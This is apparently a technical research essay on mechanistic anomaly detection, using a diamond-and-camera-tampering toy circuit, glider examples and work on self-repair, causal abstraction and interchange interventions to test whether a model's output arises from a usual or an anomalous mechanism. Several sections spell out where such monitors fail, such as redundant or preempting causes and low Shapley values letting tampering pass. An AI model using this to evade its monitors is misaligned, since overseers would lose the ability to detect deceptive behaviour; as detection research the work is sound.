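Christiano's formal problem is about explaining f(x*) − E[f], the new input's difference from the trusted average, using the mechanisms that explain why f varies on the trusted set. Measuring effects from a fixed reference can give a different answer when part of the output never varies. Take the earlier sum of a diamond term a and a tampering term b, and add a term c that is 100 on every trusted and new input:

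f = a + b + c

If every term is 0 at the reference, the average total effect on the trusted set is 100.6, and c carries 99.4% of it. With ε = 0.02, the smallest sufficient set contains only c. On the tampered input, c carries 100 of the total 101 (99.0%), so c alone is still sufficient and a sufficiency check doesn't detect the tampering. But a, not c, explains all of the variance on the trusted set. The tampered input's difference from the average is also the same as it was without c, with −0.6 from a and +1 from b.

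We can get the same advantage with path effects by drawing references from the trusted set and averaging over them as before. The average total effect is then f(x*) − E[f]. To estimate the variance, we draw two trusted inputs at random, square the effect of changing one into the other, average over many pairs and halve the result. Repeating this with only the paths in S open shows how much of the variance S can reproduce. Squaring stops positive and negative effects from cancelling.

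In the OR circuit, two random trusted inputs differ in H1 with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Half of this is 0.24, which equals the whole variance of f, so H1 alone is enough to explain that variance.

| Input | f(x*) − E[f] | Average effect through H1 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), diamond present | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0,0), no diamond | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| (0,1), camera tampered | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1 |

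This seems the best of the path-based versions because it needs no specially chosen reference and works whether the output is 0 or 1. It is constructed from the definitions and takes many more runs of the network for each new input.

ARC's notion of explained variance differs from this one in how we leave out a mechanism. With path effects, we run the network and hold some values at their reference. ARC instead wants an argument that estimates how the output varies from the weights and the distribution of inputs, for example by working out variances and covariances layer by layer. We then leave out a mechanism by simplifying that argument. In Xu's example, two sensors each occasionally fire by mistake, and an argument could assume that they never do so together. If they do so once in 1,000 cases, the assumption loses one part in 1,000 of the explanation on average, but all of it on an input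 where somebody has made both sensors fire. A threshold of 99.9% therefore allows the assumption, and the input looks anomalous.

No arrow in the graph represents two mistakes happening together, so blocking the paths that carry the mistakes would also remove each sensor's ordinary errors. ARC's method is more precise because it removes only the combination. However, we can already measure path effects, while ARC's method depends on a theory of explanation that ARC has not finished.

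### Two gliders that imitate one

ARC worked through its idea on a hypothetical example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that update at every step by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. In the example, scientists know none of this and see only the readings of two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B, train a model that reproduces the readings, and look inside it for the cause of the correlation.

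Now suppose one glider crosses A and a different one crosses B 100 steps later. The readings are the same as when a single glider crosses both, but ARC wants a detector to treat this as a different mechanism.

To test the path criteria, let U = 1 if a glider travels from A to B, V = 1 if a second glider crosses only A, and W = 1 if a third crosses only B, each at the right time. Sensor A fires if U or V is 1, sensor B fires if U or W is 1, and the outcome is 1 if both fire. The reference is an empty grid.

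| Effect through | One glider (U = 1) | Two gliders (V = W = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 |
| V alone | 0 | 0 |
| W alone | 0 | 0 |
| V and W together | 0 | 1 |

The sufficiency test flags the imitation because U carries none of the effect. The exclusion test works only if we test V and W together, since neither has an effect alone. Profile matching also measures each path alone, so it gives the imitation the profile (0, 0, 0), the same as an empty grid, and flags it only if we compare it with trusted inputs on which both sensors fire. ARC's 2026 overview of its research similarly notes that deception can arise from how a model's parts interact, even if every part is harmless by itself.

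The result of the worst-case rule depends on which behaviour we want explained. In one of ARC's illustrations, a glider causes the pattern on 0.004% of steps, unrelated events at A and B cause it on 0.0001%, and an acorn (a small pattern that grows in all directions) causes it on 0.000001%. Coincidences account for about 2.4% of all patterns. If the scientists require an explanation of 99.9% of the patterns, it can leave out acorns but must include coincidences, so the rule passes the two gliders.

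ARC proposes explaining the correlation between the sensors instead of the number of patterns. Coincidences add nothing to the correlation, so the scientists can leave them out of the explanation, and the rule flags the two gliders. Acorns do contribute to the correlation, but if they account for only 0.01% of it, the rule flags them too. The threshold also determines how the rule treats some borderline cases, such as a glider that hits debris, starts to fall apart and recovers when it hits more debris. ARC expects the rule to count it as a glider only if such double collisions are common enough on the trusted set. Gliders from an unusual source, such as a pattern that emits them repeatedly, have a novel but harmless cause, and the basic rule would flag them.

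This test was easy because U was already a variable in the graph. If the graph contained only the two sensors, both inputs would have the values (1,1), and no path criterion could distinguish them. A finer graph would include the cells between A and B, where a travelling glider leaves a trail of activity that the two separate gliders don't. ARC's explanation uses the same information, since it requires the five cells of a glider to appear and nothing to get in its way. Before running this test on a trained network, somebody would have to find the equivalent of those cells.

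### Published methods that come closest

Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, object that mediation analysis divides up an effect without showing which parts of a causal model explain a particular event well. One of their scores measures how improbable each step was, given its causes. Suppose that on trusted inputs the diamond is missing with probability 0.4 and someone rigs the cameras with probability 0.001, independently of each other, and that rigged cameras always show a diamond. Each step's share of the improbability of a tampered case is proportional to the logarithm of its probability, so the rigging accounts for 88%, the missing diamond for 12% and the picture for none. The score points to the right cause here, but a rare event can score highly without affecting the output. The paper therefore also requires every event in a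 pathway to help explain the outcome.

The detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* use a model's internal features to flag test inputs that differ substantially from the training environment. Keenan and colleagues instead ask how well trusted inputs can explain the model's output on a new input. They make many small random changes to the trained weights and record how the loss on each input changes. For the new input, they treat the model's own answer as the correct label. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. For image classifiers, they average the new input's correlations with the trusted inputs in each class and take the highest average, because a normal image should resemble at least one class. This is similar to comparing profiles only among inputs with the same output.

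Keenan and colleagues' method compares dependence on weights, which can differ from dependence on paths. Suppose the OR circuit multiplies H1 by a weight w₁ and H2 by a weight w₂, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The loss on the ordinary input depends on w₁ and the threshold, and the loss on the tampered input depends on w₂ and the threshold. If all three numbers vary independently with equal variance, the shared threshold gives the two losses a correlation of about 0.5, even though the inputs have no active path in common. Their sampling changes weights more when they matter little to trusted inputs, as w₂ does here. If w₂ has nine times the variance of the others, the correlation falls to about 0.22.

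## Redundant causes and backup components

Sometimes an output has two causes, either of which is enough to produce it. In the OR circuit this happens on the input (1,1), where the diamond is in place and someone has also rigged the cameras. The total effect relative to the reference (0,0) is 1. As with the two directions of patching, we can measure one path's contribution by adding it to the reference or by removing it from the new input.

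| Path | Effect of adding it to (0,0) | Effect of removing it from (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| H1, diamond | 1 | 0 |
| H2, tampering | 1 | 0 |

A monitor that adds H2 would find that tampering alone produces the picture, and flag the input. A monitor that removes H2 would find that the picture stays the same without the tampering, and might pass the input. Passing it would be a mistake, because removing H1 from (1,1) makes no difference either, so the model would predict the diamond whether or not it was there. On the ordinary input (1,0), removing H1 changes the output from 1 to 0. A monitor that works by removal should therefore also check that the usual path still affects the output.

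Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, argue that the mediated interaction accounts for the difference between the effect of removing a component and the effect of adding it. If Y(H1, H2) is the output, the interaction in this example is Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Researchers who look for circuits usually remove components, so they tend to underrate redundant ones.

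### Overdetermination and preemption

An effect is overdetermined when two or more causes are present and each is sufficient to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example from philosophy: Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and a backup would have produced it if the first had not. For example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed.

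The OR circuit on (1,1) is a case of overdetermination. To get preemption, we can add a unit B that copies H2 when H1 is 0 and is 0 otherwise, and let Y = H1 OR B. The new circuit gives the same output as the old one on every input, and adding or removing H1 or H2 gives the same four numbers as in the table. But on (1,1), B is 0, so the tampering signal doesn't reach the output. We can only tell the two circuits apart by looking at B.

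Mueller argues that interpretability research systematically misses redundant causes. Most of this research counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. By that test, if two rocks are thrown at a bottle and either alone would break it, neither is a cause. Similarly, if two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, removing either one changes little. Mueller adds that researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold, so they can miss these small effects. The omissions may also be biased, because a network may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

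Mueller also says that under preemption, removing components one at a time finds the main cause and misses only the backup. This isn't true of the bottle, which breaks even without the main cause. In a network, it is true only if the backup doesn't fully compensate for the loss.

### Why dependence can fail along a chain

A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive. The boulder's total effect on survival is 0 because its direct path changes survival from 1 to 0 and the path through ducking changes it back to 1.

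A detector can't check a mechanism link by link, because causal dependence doesn't always carry through a chain. Suppose the predicted picture depends on an internal "diamond" signal, and the signal depends on part of the input. The picture may still not depend on that part of the input, so we have to test the whole path. Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which dependence does carry through. It is enough that the first variable can produce every value of the middle one, and that every path from the first variable to the outcome runs through the middle one. Single neurons and attention heads will rarely meet these conditions. A layer's whole residual stream might, but it is too coarse to interpret.

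The opposite mistake is to keep only components that affect the output by themselves, which can leave out the earlier components they depend on. An earlier circuit for how the small model Pythia-70M continues numbered lists included a feature that promotes the next item, but no components leading into that feature. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the next word, and found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for number sequences, to features for increasing sequences.

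### How common self-repair is, and how complete

In self-repair, later parts of a network compensate when an earlier part stops working. McGrath and colleagues studied it with 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how much the score of the model's top answer fell. They compared this with the layer's direct effect, which is the fall when everything else is held fixed. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the direct effect, even though removing a layer might also disrupt later ones. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they offset about 70% of the loss.

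Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads they found in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training method that switches units off at random, but McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name-copying heads lowers the average margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

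Those results come from narrow tasks, but Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads while several families of models ran on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word, occasionally exceeding the head's original contribution.

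Perhaps 30% of this repair involved no backup. Before computing the logits, these models divide the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division gives everything left in it a larger effect on the logits. Gong and colleagues kept the divisor fixed and still saw about 80% of the growth in the backup heads' effects, so the change in the divisor can't be the main explanation in their experiment.

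The amount of repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one of the main name-copying heads increased as GPT-2 small trained further on the name task. A detector calibrated before such training might misclassify the stronger backups as a new mechanism.

Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, since the effects of similar components usually add together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It looks in GPT-2 small for connections that matter when added but not when removed. In the name task, almost all such connections into the same component came from heads with the same function. Overdetermination would produce this pattern, but so would a later component that compensates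 for the removal.

### Idle backups and constant counterweights

A preempted cause does nothing until the main cause fails. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that what looks like self-repair is usually a counterweight, a component that always opposes the main signal, but less when the signal weakens. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. They varied the strength λ of this signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (deleted) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement).

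If a backup switches on when a signal is removed, its contribution should stay flat as the signal weakens and then jump. Most of the components Ahmad and colleagues tested instead followed a straight line, own + γλ, where λ is the strength of the signal (1 in a normal run, 0 once it is gone) and "own" and γ are constants. A component with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 in a normal run and +1 once the signal is gone, so it looks like a backup switching on even though its rule never changed. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, meaning they pushed against the signal. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the team picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

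Other results fit poorly with the idea of an idle backup. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small contributed 0.57 before anything was removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups most like the main heads had about the same effect with or without the main heads. A different backup head went from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, as ten retrieval heads disappeared one by one, heads that suppress the retrieved answer gradually stopped doing so.

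Components also often oppose each other when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this cancellation can't explain its backup heads.

A counterweight has an effect on trusted inputs, so a detector can learn about it from their path profiles. An idle backup has no effect on them, and Gong and colleagues prove that it can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement that tests one component at a time in the intact model.

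### What the remedies say about a good and a bad cause

The table applies five remedies to the input (1,1), with n standing for the number of components.

| Remedy | OR circuit | Circuit where the diamond preempts tampering | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add and remove each cause | 1 and 0 for both | 1 and 0 for both | about 2n runs |
| Find the actual cause | diamond and tampering jointly | diamond only | grows exponentially with n |
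| Remove only direct effects | 0 for both | 1 for diamond, 0 for tampering | about n runs |
| Remove the whole usual path | output stays at 1 | output stays at 1 | one run if we know the path |
| Average over orders | ½ each | ½ each | 2ⁿ runs, or fewer by sampling |

Mueller recommends testing in both directions, as do Chen and colleagues. Adding one cause at a time misses causes that work only together, and removing one at a time misses causes that can replace each other. Doing both catches both kinds but takes twice as many tests. When both causes are present, as in (1,1), the tests show that the causes are redundant but not which of them acted.

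The two tests agree more closely when the reference resembles the input. On the name task in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation between the tests of 0.51 when the reference sentences had three unrelated names, and 0.92 when they only swapped the two names. But a reference that resembles the input can also hide a mechanism, as (1,0) does in the OR circuit.

### Actual causes

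Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" for questions about what caused a particular event. In Halpern's later version, a set of variables with their actual values is a cause of an outcome if:

1. Those values and the outcome really occurred.
2. Changing the variables would have prevented the outcome, if we held some other variables, called witnesses, at the values they actually had.
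3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates witnesses with a loan example. Alice has bad credit, but the lender rejects her for being a woman and never runs the credit check. If she were a man, the lender would run the check and still reject her, because she would fail it. But if we hold "failed the check" at its actual value of no, changing her gender gets her the loan, so her gender was the cause.

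In the preemption circuit, B is the witness. Holding it at 0 and changing H1 to 0 makes the output 0, so the diamond caused the prediction and the tampering didn't. In the OR circuit no witness helps, because the output stays at 1 until we change both variables. The cause is therefore the pair, and tampering is part of it. (An earlier version of the definition counts each as a cause separately.)

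This test matches intuition better than any of the other remedies. McGrath and colleagues suggested it for deciding whether the original layer or its replacement is responsible for an output, and here it identifies the component that acted. It is less clear whether a monitor should use it. A monitor using it would accept the preempted tampering, even though the model would still have predicted the diamond if the diamond had been missing. The test also relies on a state the circuit never reaches on its own, with H1 = 0, H2 = 1 and B = 0. A large network has far too many possible sets of witnesses to try them all.

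### Direct effects only

Removing only a component's direct effect stops backups from responding, so we can find the main cause under preemption. In the OR circuit, we find neither cause this way. Redundant causes are easier to detect in real transformers, because components add their outputs to the residual stream. If two heads each add 3 to a logit, we can measure both contributions even if either head alone would have been enough to produce the same answer.

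Measuring only direct effects misses much of a mechanism. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, so a monitor limited to direct effects could miss the place where the model detects that someone has rigged the cameras. To study an indirect path without interference from backup components, we have to freeze those components. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* found that cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to later ones did not reproduce the backups' response, so the response must depend on other routes too.

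### Removing components together

If we don't know which components are redundant, we would have to test every combination, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have 2¹⁴⁴ combinations. Results for small sets don't reliably predict results for larger ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues lowered the margin between the names by 4.75 when they removed the 26 heads of the name circuit, but by only 3.68 when they removed all 144, because the other 118 heads raise the margin when the circuit is working but lower it when it isn't.

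Gong and colleagues make the search for backup heads manageable by starting from a known main mechanism. They measure how much each remaining head matters with and without that mechanism in place, then rank the heads by the increase when it is absent. This takes two runs per head plus two shared runs, or 284 runs for the 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

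A monitor can naturally take the main mechanism to be the paths that are together sufficient on the trusted set. If it removes those paths and the output remains, something else can produce it. This test flags (1,1) in both circuits, including the one where the tampering did nothing. But it would also flag harmless backups. On ordinary sentences, GPT-2 small keeps 89% of its margin when its three main name-copying heads are removed. The monitor would have to compare how much remains on a new input with how much remains on trusted ones, and it could miss tampering that adds little to an already strong backup.

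### Averaging over orders

The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a path's effect over every order in which we could add the paths. On (1,1), whichever path we add first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages ½. Shapley values always sum to the total effect, while the effects we get here by adding or removing each path on its own do not. But the aspirin patient's treatment and aspirin also get ½ each, so the average doesn't distinguish causes that can replace each other from causes that only work together.

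Redundancy also lowers the Shapley value of a bad cause. If nine good paths and one bad path would each be enough to produce the behavior, the bad path gets a value of only 0.1, which may fall below a detector's threshold. Computing exact values for 144 attention heads is infeasible, and even estimating them from 1,000 sampled orders takes about 144,000 model runs for each input.

Haghighat and Janzing point out that averaging is needed only when a cause's contribution depends on which other causes we have already counted. Their score for rare events avoids averaging, but it doesn't distinguish the two circuits. With the same probabilities as before, tampering gets 93% of the score on (1,1) in both circuits, even though tampering had no part in producing the output under preemption.

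## Causal abstraction and sameness at the level of the algorithm

When the main name-copying heads of GPT-2 small stop working, backup heads copy the name instead. This is a new mechanism if we compare heads, but the same one if we describe the model as finding the repeated name and writing the other name. A test of sameness therefore needs a rule about how much detail counts. Two different inputs almost never give a network identical activations, so at the finest level of detail almost every input has its own mechanism.

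*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an example from philosophy. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that crimson caused the peck would be misleading, and "red" describes the cause better, because the bird would have pecked at a scarlet target too.

They also describe a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Neuron 1 holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, neuron 2 does the same for x₂ − x₁, and neuron 3 holds x₁ + x₂. The output is half the sum of the three neurons' values.

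| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output | Is the first number larger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 | yes |
| (9, 2) | 7 | 0 | 11 | 9 | yes |
| (3, 9) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 9 | no |

The values of neurons 1 and 3 differ between the top two rows, but in both rows the network returns the first number because it is larger. The bottom two rows have the same output, 9, but we might say the reasons are different. The single yes or no in the last column captures both facts.

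### When a simpler model is true of a network

Causal abstraction is a relation in which a simpler causal model correctly predicts what interventions on a more detailed one will do. To claim that it holds, we need the simpler model and an alignment. The alignment assigns each variable of the simpler model a group of neurons, with a rule for translating the neurons' values into values of that variable. It ignores any neurons left over. If L is the network, H the simpler model and τ the translation, then for every input x and every intervention i that we can translate,

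τ(Lᵢ(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

On the left side, we intervene in the network and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the input and the intervention, then run the simpler model, which must give the same result.

Causal abstraction requires more than matching outputs. For the network in the table, the rule "return x₁ if the first number is larger, otherwise x₂" gives the right output for every input. Suppose we run the network on (9, 2) but give neurons 1 and 2 the values they have on (3, 9), which are 0 and 6. Neuron 3 still holds 11, so the output is (0 + 6 + 11)/2 = 8.5. The matching change to the rule is to switch its answer to "is the first number larger?" to "no", and it then returns 2. The rule fails this test because the two neurons also carry the size of the difference, although Geiger and colleagues present it as a valid abstraction. A simpler model of the network that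 kept the size would pass.

Mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction in which the simpler model has three variables, for the input, the chosen neurons and the output. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter relation that also matches each component of the simpler model to a part of the network. This relation is closer to what "the same mechanism" suggests, but the paper leaves open how often typical abstractions satisfy it.

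### Swapping values between two inputs

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction attached. Consider a task with four objects, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural simpler model has one variable for whether the left pair matches and another for whether the right pair does. To test the left variable:

1. Choose a base input, such as (A, A, B, C), and a source input, such as (D, E, F, F). The correct answer to each is "false", because exactly one pair matches.
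2. In the simpler model, replace the base's left value with the source's. Now neither pair matches, so the model predicts "true".
3. Run the network on the source and store the values of the neurons aligned with the left variable.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite those neurons with the stored values, and see whether the answer is "true".

This is a demanding test because neither input gives that answer by itself. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the simpler model agree. A score of 1 means they agree on every swap, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, though another simpler model might also score 1.

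### Finding the variables by rotation

A swap can fail because we chose the wrong neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two neurons. The network computes "p and q" by rotating the point (p, q) through 20°, adding the two coordinates and outputting "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing p with the source's value should change the output to "true". But if we copy the first neuron, which is −0.34 on the base and 0.60 on the source, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs "false".

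Each neuron contains a mixture of p and q. If we rotate the neurons' values back by 20°, the coordinates become p and q. We can then copy the first coordinate and rotate forward again, which gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88 and the answer "true".

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many rotated coordinates to give each variable. For many pairs of inputs, the method rotates the layer's values, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back and compares the network's answer with the simpler model's prediction. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement, while the network's weights stay fixed. Grant and colleagues describe the leftover coordinates as holding activity that doesn't matter for the behavior. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that also learns how many coordinates each variable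 needs.

Geiger and colleagues applied the search to a small network trained on the four-object task. At the first layer, it found an alignment with 100% accuracy for the two-variable model, while a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 60%. They then tested whether the "left pair matches" coordinates merely stored the first object, and accuracy was near chance.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model tested on sentence pairs differing in one word. The simpler model had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and it also reached 100%. But the coordinates for that variable split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. The network was storing the two words, and later layers could work out the relation. We therefore can't tell from a perfect score at one level of description how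 the network represents the variable.

The search can also find structure that training didn't create. In an untrained network that performed at chance, the search could raise the accuracy when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, but not when the layer was small.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, introduced a related test called causal scrubbing in 2022. A hypothesis about what each part of a network computes implies which inputs are interchangeable for that part. For example, if a head only detects whether a name is repeated, its output on one sentence with a repeated name should work equally well in place of its output on another. Scrubbing replaces activations throughout the network with activations from randomly chosen inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, then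 measures how much of the original performance remains.

An interchange intervention usually changes something that should matter and checks for the predicted change in the output. Scrubbing instead changes only what shouldn't matter and checks that performance doesn't drop. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that we can read the result either as a test of a simplified explanation or as a measure of the chosen components' effect.

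In the OR circuit, suppose the hypothesis is that only H1 matters. Scrubbing then replaces H2 with its value on a random trusted input, which is always 0, so the outputs on trusted inputs don't change. On the tampered input (0,1), the output falls from 1 to 0, so the hypothesis fails there. On (1,1), the output stays at 1 because the diamond is enough by itself, so scrubbing misses the tampering, just as the sufficiency test did.

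### For which inputs an explanation holds

An accuracy of 78% could mean that an explanation is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. The second possibility matters more here, because the network may use a different mechanism on the inputs where the explanation fails. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to tell the two cases apart.

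They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap indicates a fault in the explanation rather than an ordinary mistake by the network. Two inputs are interchange-consistent if, for every variable in the simpler model, swapping its value between them gives the predicted output in both directions. They then draw a graph with a dot for each input and a line between every consistent pair. The density of a group is the share of its pairs that are connected. If every pair is connected, the group is a clique, and the explanation holds for all swaps within it.

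Finding the largest clique is generally infeasible, and a few stray failures would break up a large one. Li and colleagues therefore look for near-cliques with a density of at least 98%. They start from each of the ten best-connected inputs, repeatedly add whichever input keeps the density highest, and keep the largest resulting group, which they call a bucket. After removing it, they can search the remaining inputs for another. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket an unseen input belongs to, using either hand-labeled properties of the input or features from a sparse autoencoder.

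They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to judge whether the statement "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" is true, where each o is a simple comparison between two tokens. The network was right 99.7% of the time. They deliberately began with a crude hypothesis that had a variable only for the final answer. Using distributed alignment search, they found a partial match at one position in layer 7, with an accuracy of about 0.78.

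The graph split into two buckets, one where "o₁ and o₂" was false and one where it was true. Swaps usually worked within each bucket and failed between them, as we would expect if the position held only o₃. In the first bucket the answer is o₃, and in the second it is always "true", so swapping o₃ within either bucket gives the right answer. If the position held exactly o₃, a swap would fail only when the source's o₃ is false and the two inputs differ on "o₁ and o₂". If o₁, o₂ and o₃ are each true half the time, this happens for 0.5 × 0.375, or about 19%, of random pairs, giving an accuracy of 0.81, close to the observed figure.

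Li and colleagues then added "o₁ and o₂" to the hypothesis as a variable. They found a near-perfect match for it at a later position and a partial match at an earlier one. Splitting the inputs by the partial match separated out o₁. They conclude that the network computes "o₁ and o₂" first and then combines it with o₃. An equivalent formula, (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃), would give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

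**Entity binding.** Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model, read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?" It was right more than 98% of the time. Li and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the name there. They swapped the whole layer-15 vector at the last token between prompts.

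Only 24% of pairs were consistent. The near-clique consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the hypothesis mostly failed for questions about the middle statements. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by inspecting each position, but here it emerged from the graph.

| How the bucket was chosen | Swap accuracy | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the statement | 90% | 81% |
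| Classifier using internal features | 98% | 97% |

Density is lower than accuracy because a pair counts only if both swaps work. If each swap succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the other, the density would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

Of the three experiments, this one is closest to the problem of detecting a different mechanism. The model answers questions about the middle statements correctly, but position alone doesn't explain how. It may use another method for them or represent middle positions less distinctly, and membership in the bucket doesn't show which.

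In the third experiment, on factual recall, Li and colleagues looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state that represents the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and other attributes. They trained the alignment so that swapping this part would change the language but not the other attributes. On held-out inputs, accuracy was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were consistent. But accuracy was about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within one of Spanish-speaking cities. A classifier using internal features reproduced the buckets with 90% accuracy.

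The 98% accuracy within a single-language bucket shows only that the swap does little damage. If we swap the language between London and Chicago, the predicted answer is still English, so the swap would succeed even if those coordinates contained nothing about language. Only swaps between cities with different languages test whether the coordinates represent language, and most of those failed. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the alignment failed to capture language in general.

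### Using a bucket to test a new input

Li and colleagues designed buckets to improve explanations, but we could adapt them to detect anomalies. We would choose a simpler model of the usual mechanism, find a near-clique among the trusted inputs, and swap values between a new input and members of that group. A new input belongs to the group if it is consistent with nearly all of them, and otherwise we would flag it. With 100 trusted inputs and one variable, this takes about 200 patched runs.

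In the OR circuit, let the simpler model be "the output is 1 if the diamond is present", with "diamond present" aligned with H1. As before, 60% of the trusted inputs are (1,0) and 40% are (0,0). The table shows the result of putting a trusted input's H1 into the new input. Putting the new input's H1 into a trusted input always gives the output the simpler model predicts, because H2 is 0 on every trusted input.

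| New input | Output with H1 = 1 (predicted: 1) | Output with H1 = 0 (predicted: 0) | Consistent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), diamond present | 1 | 0 | 100% of trusted inputs |
| (0,1), camera tampered | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| (1,1), both | 1 | 1 | 60% |

The test flags both inputs with tampering, including (1,1), which scrubbing did not flag. But this works only because the trusted set includes inputs without a diamond. If the set contained only (1,0), every swap would match and the test would group the tampered inputs with the trusted ones, for the same reason that swaps between English-speaking cities succeed. The trusted set must therefore include different values of every variable in the simpler model.

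Swapping values directly also seems safer than relying on the classifier. A classifier trained on two buckets has to put every input in one of them, even if the model handles that input in some third way. It learns which features went with each bucket, and a new mechanism might leave those features unchanged.

Someone still has to supply the task and the hypothesis. Li and colleagues describe their method as a structured search, not a general solution, and they tested mostly hypotheses with a single variable. With several interacting variables, small errors could add up until no large bucket remained. A vague hypothesis would also put different mechanisms in the same bucket, as the crude hypothesis did within each half of the logic task.

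All the inputs in the three experiments were also of the same kind as the ones used to build the graph, and the network had answered them correctly. A suspicious input may be of a different kind, and the network may have answered it incorrectly. To predict the result of some swaps, we need to know the true values of the suspicious input's variables, such as whether the diamond is there, which is what we were trying to find out. The OR circuit avoids this difficulty because the swap that reveals the tampering uses only the trusted input's value, but a simpler model with more variables might not avoid it.

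### How certain an accuracy score is

Interchange accuracy is estimated from a sample of swaps. Asiaee points out that researchers often check the score as it comes in, stop when it looks good, or go looking for failures. An ordinary confidence interval assumes they fixed the sample size in advance. Even with a fixed sample size, 1,000 swaps determine the accuracy only to within about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, using a standard bound that makes no assumption about the variance.

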